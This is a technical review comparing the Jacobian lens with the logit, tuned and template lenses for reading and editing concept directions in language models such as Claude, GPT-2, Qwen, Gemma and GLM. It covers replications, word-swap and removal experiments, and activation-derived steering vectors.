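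Gurnee and colleagues tested several versions of the J-lens. Nanda concludes from these tests that later positions account for most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens, because versions restricted to a single position do only mildly better. Gurnee and colleagues describe the results as fairly consistent across versions, so the importance of later positions is open to interpretation.

### What the average keeps

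A Jacobian from a single text combines a direction's general effect on the model's output with its effect specific to that text. Suppose pushing along a direction raises *spider*'s score by 0.5 in every text, and also raises *eight*'s score by 2 in the 1% of texts with a question about how many legs an animal has. A Jacobian from one of those texts would associate the direction mainly with *eight*. Averaged over all texts, the increases are 0.5 for *spider* and 0.02 for *eight*, so the J-lens reads the direction as *spider*.

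The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the project, wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with colleagues. They call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" and say it separates what the model is ready to report from what merely affects its output in one context.

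Averaging also loses information. If a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the score in every text. An instruction such as "give the opposite" may work this way, because the words it promotes depend on the input. The loss can be large, at least in small models. In the Query Lens experiments, most of a feature's effect at layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B varied from text to text.

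The J-lens should also be less likely than the tuned lens to read out the final answer before the model has computed it. According to Nanda, this is because a Jacobian measures the response to an infinitesimal change in the activations, which is too small to trigger the later computation that a regression from early to late activations would capture.

### How J-lens directions compare with unembedding directions in Claude

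Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine between each token's J-lens direction and its unembedding direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then averaged it over the vocabulary. The two directions are nearly at right angles in roughly the first third of the model. The average cosine climbs from near zero to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the model's depth, and approaches 1 in the last few layers.

For small edits of equal length, this cosine implies that the uncorrected direction is about 70% as effective as the corrected one at layer 58. In the first third of the model, it should have almost no effect. These estimates are for the effect on a word's average score at the current and all later positions. If someone edits the last position and only wants to change the next word, the direct path matters more, and $u_w$ may do better than the cosine suggests. Large edits may also behave differently,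 since pushes along $u_w$ worked from early layers of Gemma-3-4B-it.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens directions in Claude's early layers are crowded into a small part of the available space. This crowding could explain why they are at right angles to the unembedding directions, even if tokens don't have completely different directions in those layers. A vector spread evenly over $d$ dimensions has only a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length in any particular $k$ of them, so its cosine with a direction confined to those $k$ dimensions is typically at most $\sqrt{k/d}$. If the J-lens directions occupied 1% of the dimensions, for example, their cosines with ordinary unembedding directions would rarely exceed 0.1, whatever the early layers represent.

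Neither lens gives meaningful readings in the first third of the model, which doesn't help decide between the explanations. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain such content in a form the J-lens can't read.

The two lenses' directions become similar at earlier layers than their readings do. Even as the cosine rises to 0.7, the lenses rarely have the same top token, and their probabilities differ about as much as at any depth. From layer 62 onward the readings converge, and in the last few layers they are practically identical. A cosine of 0.7 is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions, but the remaining difference is large enough to change which of tens of thousands of tokens ranks first.

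### Color, Mars, red

On the prompt that requires Sonnet 4.5 to work out *Mars* before answering *red*, the J-lens's top reading from layer 38 to layer 92 is first *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The logit lens also gives *Mars* and *red* in the same upper layers, but below layer 58 its top readings are fragments such as *vah*, *valea* and *general*. So on this prompt the correction adds the earlier *color* step but doesn't change the readings of the two most important steps.

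Other prompts gave similar results. When Claude had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, both lenses showed *nine* and then *seven*, but only the J-lens showed *arithmetic* and *math* in earlier layers. The lenses differed most on a protein sequence and a face drawn in keyboard characters, where the J-lens gave a coherent series of readings and the logit lens gave mostly noise.

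Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens "quite useful in practice". They say that it captures much of the same content as their Jacobian lens in the layers where the logit lens works.

### Finding the unspoken step

The six sets of prompts on which the tuned lens did badly can also be used to compare the other two lenses systematically. They cover multi-step questions, associations, other languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes in poetry and typos. A lens recovers the unspoken intermediate word "at $k$" if the word is among its top $k$ tokens in at least one layer. The score combines the recovery rates for many values of $k$, and a lens that always ranks that word first gets 1.

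The J-lens beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step questions and associations and substantially on the other four sets. Averaging over only ten texts was enough for the J-lens to beat both of the other lenses, so a thousand texts don't seem necessary for that.

A word counts as recovered if it appears at any layer, so a lens that misses it at layer 45 still gets full credit if the word appears at layer 75. Nanda points out that this could hide an advantage of the J-lens in the earlier layers, where a researcher might want to intervene. The modest lead on multi-step questions fits the Mars example, in which the word eventually appears in both lenses' readouts.

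### Removing a word's direction

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on these directions. For each lens, they zeroed the activation's component along the intermediate word's direction and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

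The factor of two is hard to interpret because the test doesn't hold the size of the edit fixed. Removing a direction changes the activation by the length of its component along that direction, which can differ between lenses. For small edits, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's length, so a component 1.4 times as long would double it. A longer component would favour the J-lens if it shows that Claude stores more of the word there. But the extra length could also come from something that many J-lens directions share. The KL divergence can't rule this out, because it measures only how much the predictions changed, not which words they moved toward.

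Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used some of the controls that would help. They studied Minerva-7B, an open model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They gave it prompts containing a false statement and picked 25 cases in which it repeated the falsehood although the true answer ranked high in the J-lens. Removing the false word's direction at layers 19 to 29 of 32 restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction never restored it.

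Davide and Collovà describe the removed direction as coming from the J-lens or the plain unembedding. That suggests the J-lens correction mattered little at these depths. This is plausible if Minerva resembles Claude, where the two directions are already close by 60% of the way through the layers. The result shows that a particular word's direction matters, but removing that direction also lowers the false word's score along the direct path. The true answer may then score highest simply because its main competitor's score fell, even if no later layer uses the direction.

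Nanda expects errors in a direction to matter more for edits than for readings. Suppose a model stores a word along a direction $g$, and a researcher removes the component along an estimate whose cosine with $g$ is $\rho$. The fraction of the stored component that remains along $g$ is

$$1 - \rho^2.$$

If an estimated direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true one, removing it leaves about half of the true component in place. Researchers can compensate by pushing in the opposite direction, but this also adds more of the estimate's error. Nanda's group encountered this problem in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases like "what does it mean". These phrases appeared in J-lens readings of puns and other ambiguous sentences. Removing their directions had little effect, but pushing against them made the model recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay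 less often.

### Exchanging one word for another

To exchange a word $s$ for a word $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ and use its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ to find how much of each direction the activation contains:

$$c = V^{+}h = \begin{pmatrix} c_s \\ c_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

They then exchange the two numbers and leave everything outside the plane of the two directions alone. Multiplied out, the edited activation is

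$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

A swap therefore moves the activation along the difference between the two words' directions, by an amount set by how much more of $s$ than of $t$ the activation contains. If the model hardly represents $s$ along that direction, the swap does almost nothing.

In one example, Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with *8*, and using the J-lens to replace *spider* with *ant* makes it answer *6*. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, J-lens swaps produced the answer for the new intermediate word in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often in all three. As with removal, part of the gap could arise because a lens that finds less of the source word also makes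 a smaller edit.

Gurnee and colleagues also wrote 16 prompt templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as "the capital of France is", and edited Claude's activations to swap the named item for another of its kind. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the edit. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the number swaps did. Swaps worked better when the original activation was closer to the source word's direction. Claude may represent small numbers along other directions in these tasks, or it may compute with them without using token directions.

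### Whether later layers use the new word

A swap could succeed without any multi-step reasoning. Nanda gives the example of "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If *Paris* is roughly *France* plus a direction for capital cities, and *Rome* is *Italy* plus the same direction, then

$$u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}} \approx u_{\text{Italy}} - u_{\text{France}}.$$

Swapping *France* for *Italy* would then be nearly the same edit as swapping *Paris* for *Rome*. The model could answer *Rome* even if later layers only passed the edit along.

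If swapping the intermediate word worked only because the swap contained some of the answer, it should take effect at the same layers as swapping the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing the two swaps at different depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda finds this convincing, and the result fits a model that uses the country first and the capital later.

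Arithmetic gives even clearer evidence. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Sonnet 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping *42* for *63* in the upper half of the model raised the probability of *70*, which is 63 + 7. Swapping *21* for *63* raised the probability of *133*, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The direct path would promote *63* in both cases. The same new number led to two different answers, so the later layers must have continued the calculation from the step where it was inserted.

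A model doesn't always use a direction that a lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight short passages without naming their language. For a Spanish passage, the word *Spanish* appeared in the J-lens at comparable rates in four tasks: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and noticing a switch to another language. Swapping *Spanish* for *French* changed the language Claude named, and it changed Claude's answer about a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

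These experiments used corrected directions, so they are only partial evidence that the unembedding directions themselves keep their meaning. In the upper half of Sonnet 4.5, where the arithmetic swaps were done, the corrected and unembedding directions are similar enough that an uncorrected swap might also work. The correction should matter much more between layers 38 and 58.

### The challenge from GPT-2

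An independent replication posted to an online forum came to the opposite conclusion about the value of the correction. The logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of the 23 tested in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer the two were effectively tied, with ranks of 220 and 221.

A simple programming error seems unlikely. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$, and its gradients matched measured changes in the network to better than one part in a million.

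The score was the median rank, over 60 texts, that each lens gave to the model's own most likely next token. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens had a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer. The J-lens had a median rank in the thousands at early layers, which fell to between about 5 and 38 only in the last two layers.

Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness in Claude. When they scored the three lenses on agreement with the model's next-token predictions, the J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than the plain logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they designed the lens to find what an activation could make the model say, now or later, not what it will say next. So the main result from GPT-2 doesn't contradict the paper. The replication didn't include the tests on which the J-lens did better, which covered unspoken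 intermediate words, removals and swaps.

There is also a mathematical reason for the J-lens to predict poorly. Near a typical activation $h_0$, a first-order approximation to the activation at the top is

$$h_L(h) \approx h_L(h_0) + J(h - h_0) = Jh + \big[h_L(h_0) - Jh_0\big].$$

The J-lens keeps $Jh$ and drops the constant in brackets. The tuned lens learns such a constant, which accounted for nearly all of its advantage in Claude's early layers.

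The replication itself found that token frequency affects the results. GPT-2's final step adds a constant to each token's score, and this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, so most of that lens's apparent success at layer 0 came from favoring common tokens. The J-lens also got worse and still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. Its median rank at layer 0 became 40,992 in a vocabulary of 50,257, which is worse than a random ordering would give.

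The second test is harder to dismiss. The replication measured how much probability each lens gave to the next five tokens when applied at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The J-lens should do better on the later tokens, because it averages over effects on later positions, but it did worse on all five. The gap in log-probability was about 8 to 9 nats (units of the natural logarithm). In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 nats for the next token to about 7 for the fifth.

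With a gap of 8 nats, the J-lens probably did worse than a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary, which would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token. It could have done better only if the logit lens's own loss was below 2.8 nats, which is unlikely for a word several places ahead. A loss above 10.8 nats means the J-lens was confidently predicting the wrong words. Log-probability penalizes misplaced confidence severely, and it doesn't show whether relevant words ranked fairly high. But if the J-lens shows what a model is disposed to say soon, this is still a poor result for GPT-2.

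The replication's results may be partly due to how it estimated the average. Increasing the number of texts from 30 to 150 hardly changed the results, but leaving out the first tokens of each text mattered far more. In GPT-2 small, the average of the J-lens's median ranks in early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 when the calculation skipped the first 16 positions, and to 408 when it skipped the first 32. The first tokens in a text often have extremely long activation vectors, which may have dominated the average. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from leaving them out in Claude. Even with the best setting, the J-lens lost the comparison at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small.

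GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, which failed on several later models. A direct test of the paper's claim would need to use questions whose unspoken steps GPT-2 can work out, and score the lenses on those steps or on the effects of edits. For now, the replication shows that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's output poorly, and it gives some reason to doubt that the lens works well in very small models.

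### A replication on Qwen

Nanda and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the tests of intermediate words on Qwen 3.6 27B, which is far larger than GPT-2. They averaged over 25 texts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four positions because the activations there had such large norms. They had to write new prompts to suit the model's abilities. For comparison, they repeated the reading and swapping with the logit lens, and also with the intermediate word's Chinese equivalent and with the final answer.

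| Prompts | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Other languages | replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Typos | replicated |
| Associations | low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Multi-step facts | swaps had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Poetry | failed |
| Arithmetic | failed |

Nanda counts the associations as a success because only one word was counted as correct for each new prompt, though several would have been reasonable. The failures on poetry and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model.

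The result for multi-step facts matters most for editing. In Qwen, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate words, so the test does not clearly show that later layers used the new intermediate word. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs like *France* and *Paris* whose directions are closely related. For such pairs, the direct path could explain a successful swap. The evidence that later layers work with J-lens directions is therefore much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

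Nanda's overall view is still favourable. Based on the paper's quantitative comparisons, Nanda accepts that the J-lens is better than the logit lens, but treats it as a noisy approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. Nanda finds it surprising that applying the unembedding to intermediate layers works at all. One suggested explanation is that many parts of a model need to use the same direction for each concept, and almost any direction would do. If training nudges that direction even slightly toward the word's output direction, those nudges would add up over many texts, while nudges in other directions would cancel out.

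### The average depends on activations that real text never produces

Mackey and colleagues studied which parts of the Jacobian survive the averaging. From any activation, only a minority of directions lead to other activations that the model might produce on real text, and they split the Jacobian into a part for these realistic directions and a part for the rest. They proved that if activations are sums of a few concept directions, a J-lens built only from the realistic directions maps each concept to a weighted average of the model's outputs when the concept is present, minus the average when it is absent. This is close to a difference of means, taken at the output.

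In their experiments, this version was substantially worse than the ordinary J-lens, even though it depends only on what the model does with real text. In the middle and later layers, the realistic parts of the Jacobian largely cancelled when averaged over texts. Much of the J-lens's output therefore comes from how the model responds to activations that don't occur naturally. Training doesn't directly control those responses, and Mackey and colleagues proved that two networks can behave identically on real text and still have different J-lenses.

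This is a bigger problem for reading activations than for editing them. A reading should describe what the model does with a real activation, but the J-lens partly describes what the model would do with an artificial one. Edits such as pushes and swaps usually create artificial activations, so a researcher making them needs to know how the model responds to such activations. However, the J-lens measures that response only for very small changes, and researchers often make much larger ones.

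## Concept vectors from tokens and from activations compared

The Jacobian lens partly measures how a model responds to artificial activations, while a difference of means is computed only from real ones. Several studies have compared the two kinds of direction on the same task, and two have decomposed activation-derived vectors to see how much of their effect comes from tokens' directions.

### Splitting a concept vector

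To get activation-derived vectors for Claude, Gurnee and colleagues asked it "Tell me about" one concept after another and recorded the activation just before each reply. From each concept's activation they subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector $c$ as a sum of J-lens directions and kept the remainder $r$:

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i v_i + r,\qquad a_i \ge 0.$$

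A search procedure picks 16 J-lens directions $v_i$ and weights $a_i$ to make the remainder as short as it can. The limit of 16 is essential because a model has more tokens than dimensions, so an unrestricted sum of J-lens directions could usually reproduce any vector.

The sum held a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance (its squared length), so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Whether the sum contains the concept has to be tested by editing, because this share is weak evidence either way. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, for example, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would also capture about 6% of an arbitrary vector's variance.

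Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Before Claude answered, they replaced the item it had chosen with another from the same category at every token position, for example replacing *soccer* with *rugby*. The new item was never among Claude's ten most likely answers before the swap.

| Vectors used for the swap | New item among the top five outputs |
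|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the two words | 88% |
| Sums of 16 J-lens directions | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |

All the edits had the same length. Otherwise the remainder would have had a large advantage, because it is nearly four times as long as the sum. The table therefore compares effects per unit of length and doesn't show how much each part contributes to the effect of the whole vector.

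In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added a concept's vector at varying strengths throughout the user's message, and asked Claude what it noticed. At its best strength, the sum made Claude name the concept nearly as often as a pure J-lens direction did. The remainder rarely did, even at strengths several times higher, so its failure in the swaps probably wasn't just due to its length. The J-lens direction for *lightning* made Claude say the word when it described the thought and not earlier in its reply, so the edit didn't simply make the word more likely everywhere.

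The remainder's small effect could depend on J-lens directions, if later layers detect the concept in the remainder and write it along those directions. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the edits while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, at every position and layer, to their values from the unedited run. The remainder's effect fell to zero in the swaps and almost to zero in the other experiment.

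This fits their explanation, but the clamp is a weak test of it. In Claude's last few layers, J-lens directions nearly coincide with unembedding directions, so holding the coordinates fixed there nearly fixes the word's score, and almost any edit would fail to make Claude say the word. Clamping only the middle layers would be more informative.

J-lens directions therefore have a privileged role in verbal report. This follows partly from their definition, since they are the directions with the largest average effect on the model's output, which is what these experiments measure. But the definition doesn't imply that the other 93% of an activation-derived vector would have so little effect.

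### What the remainder is good for

The remainder does carry information. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalisation. Each probe was a difference of means minus a sum of 25 J-lens directions. They then showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine it was Python. The word *python* rose sharply in the J-lens, but the Python probe's output hardly changed.

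Texts that actually had a property shifted its probe's reading by three to six standard deviations, sometimes without the property's name ranking high in the J-lens. For example, a sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while *past* stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Claude continues such passages in the right tense, so it must represent the tense somewhere. The probe results don't show that it uses these particular directions, because nobody edited the activations along them.

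This agrees with the earlier result that swapping *Spanish* for *French* changed the language Claude named but not the language it wrote in. Editing along J-lens directions is probably the right way to change what Claude says about a text. Changing the tense or language of Claude's own writing may require an activation-derived vector, including its remainder.

### Removing the unembedding component

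Another way to take a vector apart is to remove the uncorrected unembedding directions of chosen words. This removes the vector's effect on those words along the direct path and leaves the indirect path. Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, works out the mathematics for vectors that make a model more or less honest. Nobody can remove the direct effect on every token, because the unembedding directions normally span the whole space, and only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. The researcher therefore has to choose a list of words, such as *lie*, *trick* and *honest*. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are their unembedding directions, the closest vector to $v$ with no direct effect on them is

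$$v_\perp = v - A^{+}A\,v,$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Gupta proposes to measure the share of the steering effect that survives:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{effect of } v_\perp}{\text{effect of } v}.$$

A $\rho$ near 0 would mean that the vector works mainly by raising or lowering the listed words directly, and a $\rho$ near 1 would mean that it works through later layers. The paper is a proposal without experimental results. Gupta acknowledges that $v_\perp$ can still directly promote words that aren't on the list. $v_\perp$ is also shorter than $v$, so a low $\rho$ could partly reflect a weaker intervention.

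Wu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on tool choice, restoring the vector's original length after the removal. They removed the difference between two tool names' directions, and also tried removing the directions of all 15 tools at once. At the layers where the difference of means most outperformed unembedding directions, 92–100% of its successful switches remained, but at the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched.

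A harder test is whether a tool's vector still works after the tool is renamed. Wu and colleagues computed vectors with one list of names, replaced the names with synonyms that start with different tokens, and added the old vectors. The table shows how many of 210 pairs switched to the new name at one middle layer of each model.

| Edit | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old vector | 44 | 13 | 27 |
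| Old vector, all old and new names' directions removed | 41 | 10 | 26 |
| Unembedding direction of the new name | 28 | 38 | 9 |
| Vector recomputed with the new names | 126 | 132 | 60 |
| Random vector | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Some of the information in an old vector must be about the tool rather than its name, because the vector can produce a name that wasn't on the list when Wu and colleagues computed it. But recomputed vectors worked far better, so most of the effect seems to depend on the names in the prompt.

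Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of a concept vector in Claude that lay along J-lens directions, which are derived from tokens, and the rest did almost nothing. Wu and colleagues removed unembedding directions from tool vectors, which then worked almost as well as before. These results may be compatible, because removing a word's unembedding direction leaves much of any component along its J-lens direction in place, unless the two directions nearly coincide. The tool vectors could therefore work through the J-lens directions of the tool names, but neither study tested this.

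Later layers can also turn different vectors into similar outputs. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors for reasoning at individual layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared how each changed the average activation at the end of the model. Vectors trained at most layers produced similar changes, but one trained at the last layer produced a different change. Comparing the earlier vectors directly with unembedding directions would therefore reveal little about their effects.

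### Features that detect a word and features that produce it

A direction can match a word's unembedding direction and still be a poor way to make the model say the word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied this with sparse-autoencoder features from the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that its vector promotes most.

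The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the *output score*, Arad and colleagues amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and found the listed token that ranked highest in the output. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the output score is approximately

$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p.$$

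In a sample of 100 random features per layer, those in the first half of both models tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the reverse was true, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

One layer-8 feature had five forms of *primary* at the top of its list and an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote *school* repeatedly, as if it had just read *primary*. So later layers used the direction, but as a record of the current word. A layer-22 feature for *hair* had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

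This is a problem for steering along unembedding directions in Gemma-2's early layers. The model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so $u_{\text{primary}}$ is also the input embedding of *primary*, apart from the gains of the final normalisation. Steering along it may well make the model continue from the word instead of outputting it.

Arad and colleagues also used the output score to choose features for steering. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, grades the resulting text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The scores below are for two layers of the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model, where higher scores are better.

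| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe comes from comparing their selected features with AxBench's original figures. Relative to their own rerun, the selected features scored 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. Dropping a feature also drops the concept it stands for, so the selected features were tested on an easier set of concepts than the other methods were. The output score is good at identifying features that will work, but it doesn't help with a concept whose only feature fails.

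Other ways of choosing features have a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the most effective ones for steering it. The correlation doesn't show whether a feature detects the behaviour or produces it.

### Estimating a J-lens direction from activations

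The J-lens has one direction per token, so it has none for *blackmail* or *photosynthesis*, which Claude's vocabulary splits into pieces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore introduces a *template lens*, which gets a word's direction from activations. Claude writes short passages that each stop just before the word would naturally appear, and never use the word itself. Gurnee and colleagues average the activations at the ends of these passages, and do the same for about 12,700 common words. If $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$ at some layer, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, the word's template is

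$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable.

The last factor is a difference of means. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance, called *whitening*, can change its direction substantially. Suppose a word's probability depends equally on two independent coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. Passages that lead up to the word will then differ from other passages about 100 times as much in the first coordinate as in the second, so the difference of means points almost entirely along the first. The whitened vector gives both coordinates equal weight.

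Stein's lemma makes the argument general. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that $w$ comes next when the activation is $x$. If $x$ has a Gaussian distribution with density $p$, then $\nabla p = -\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\,p$, and integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)] = P(w)\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

The left side is the average gradient of the word's probability, which is close to what the J-lens computes for a single token. The right side is the template, apart from its length and the small term $\lambda$. So a whitened difference of means should point roughly along the J-lens direction, even though it is calculated without a gradient.

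Gurnee and colleagues point out that the assumptions don't hold exactly. Activations aren't Gaussian, and the next word depends on earlier positions as well as on $x$. The J-lens also takes the gradient of a token's score, while the lemma takes the gradient of its probability, which depends on the scores of competing words too. Finally, the J-lens averages over effects on later positions, while a template concerns only the next word.

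The template lens works about as well as the J-lens for single-token words. On one set of multi-step questions, it was slightly worse at reading the unspoken intermediate word and somewhat better for swaps. On another set, it was better at reading and worse for swaps. For words of two to four tokens, the J-lens got much worse at both, while the template lens stayed about the same. When Claude had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for *Tchaikovsky* with the one for *Beethoven* changed its answer from *Russian* to *German*, but swapping the J-lens directions of the names' first tokens, *tch* and *beeth*, didn't.

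So a direction computed from activations can replace a token-derived one in the model's middle layers, and can also represent words that have no unembedding direction. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer in early layers, before the intermediate step. It also ranks a few words near the top for many unrelated texts. Each new word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and the researcher has to choose the vocabulary in advance.

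### Turning a dog into a cat

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, compared token-derived and activation-derived edits at the same dose. They connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, through a small network that turns each image patch into a vector. They trained only this network, so the language model's layers never learned to process images.

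In a picture of a dog on grass, J-lens directions computed by averaging gradients over 23 images instead of a thousand texts detected *dog* at the dog's patches from layer 12 of 78 onward. The logit lens did so only in the middle layers. It was also biased toward *dog*, scoring it above *cat* on patches of cats until about layer 45.

For the edits, Lee and colleagues added a vector with a dose of 0.2 at the patches that showed the dog, then asked the model about the image. They tested 12 images at two layers each, for 24 cases.

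| Vector added | Cases in which *cat* replaced *dog* |
|---|---|
| J-lens direction for *cat* | 22–24 of 24 |
| Unembedding direction for *cat* | at most 1 of 24 |
| Mean activation for cats minus mean for dogs | at most 1 of 24 |
| Random direction | at most 1 of 24 |

The first row counts cases in which the score of *cat* overtook that of *dog*, and the written answers changed too. Adding the same J-lens direction at the words of the question had no effect, so it had to be added at the animal's position. The model still gave the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. The edit seems to have changed the kind of animal the later layers detected without affecting other information about the image.

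The failure of the unembedding direction makes sense here, because the answer comes at a later position than the image, so the direct path contributes nothing. Image vectors also start out in a different part of the space from text vectors. The cosine between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer.

Unembedding directions did change the colours that Chameleon-7B reported in images, but those edits replaced the activations entirely, usually at many layers. At a dose of 1, the unembedding direction might work in GLM as well. Lee and colleagues also added the direction for *cat* without subtracting the one for *dog*. In the tool experiments, the new name's direction alone was weaker than the difference between the two names' directions. Wu and colleagues report that at layer 28 of Qwen 3 4B, the single direction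 switched 10% of pairs and the difference switched 36%.

The failure of the difference of means is more surprising, because it is the standard steering method and it came from the edited layer. One reason could be that Lee and colleagues didn't whiten it. By Stein's argument, the plain difference is weighted towards whatever varies most between images, so at a small dose its component along the directions that affect the answer may be too small to have much effect.

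The J-lens direction also failed when Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At most 1 of 12 cases changed at any dose, although the models had answered correctly before the edit. The J-lens also read these models' image patches poorly, and the logit lens did better in the late layers. Computing directions separately for each image made the edits stronger in GLM but didn't make them work in Qwen3. The Qwen3 models differ from GLM in size, family and reinforcement learning, any of which could explain the failure, and Lee and colleagues caution that four models can't separate these causes.

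## Setting an answer or changing a premise: edits in Gemma-3-4B

An edit along unembedding directions failed to replace "dog" with "cat" in GLM-5.2, but pushes along such directions worked from the early layers of Gemma-3-4B-it. One difference is that the dog edit changed a premise, something the model had to use before answering, whereas the pushes changed the answer itself. Zahedi and colleagues tried both kinds of edit in Gemma, layer by layer, with unembedding directions and with J-lens directions. Unembedding directions worked much better for changing the answer, while J-lens directions were much better for changing a premise.

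### Two ways to get *Tokyo*

One prompt gives five examples of countries and their capitals, then ends with "Q: France" and "A:". The model completes it with *Paris*. To get *Tokyo* instead, a researcher can either push the activation at the last token toward *Tokyo*, or swap *France* for *Japan* at the earlier token *France* and let the model compute the capital.

The push is

$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d_{\text{Tokyo}},$$

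where $\hat d_w$ is a direction of length one for word $w$ and the dose $\alpha$ is 1. The swap is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat d_{\text{France}})\,\hat d_{\text{France}} + s\,\lvert h\cdot\hat d_{\text{France}}\rvert\,\hat d_{\text{Japan}}.$$

The dot product measures how much of *France* the activation contains. The swap removes that amount and adds $s$ times as much along *Japan*, where the strength $s$ is 2. For both edits, Zahedi and colleagues tried $u_w$ and $J_\ell^\top u_w$ as the word's direction, each scaled to length one.

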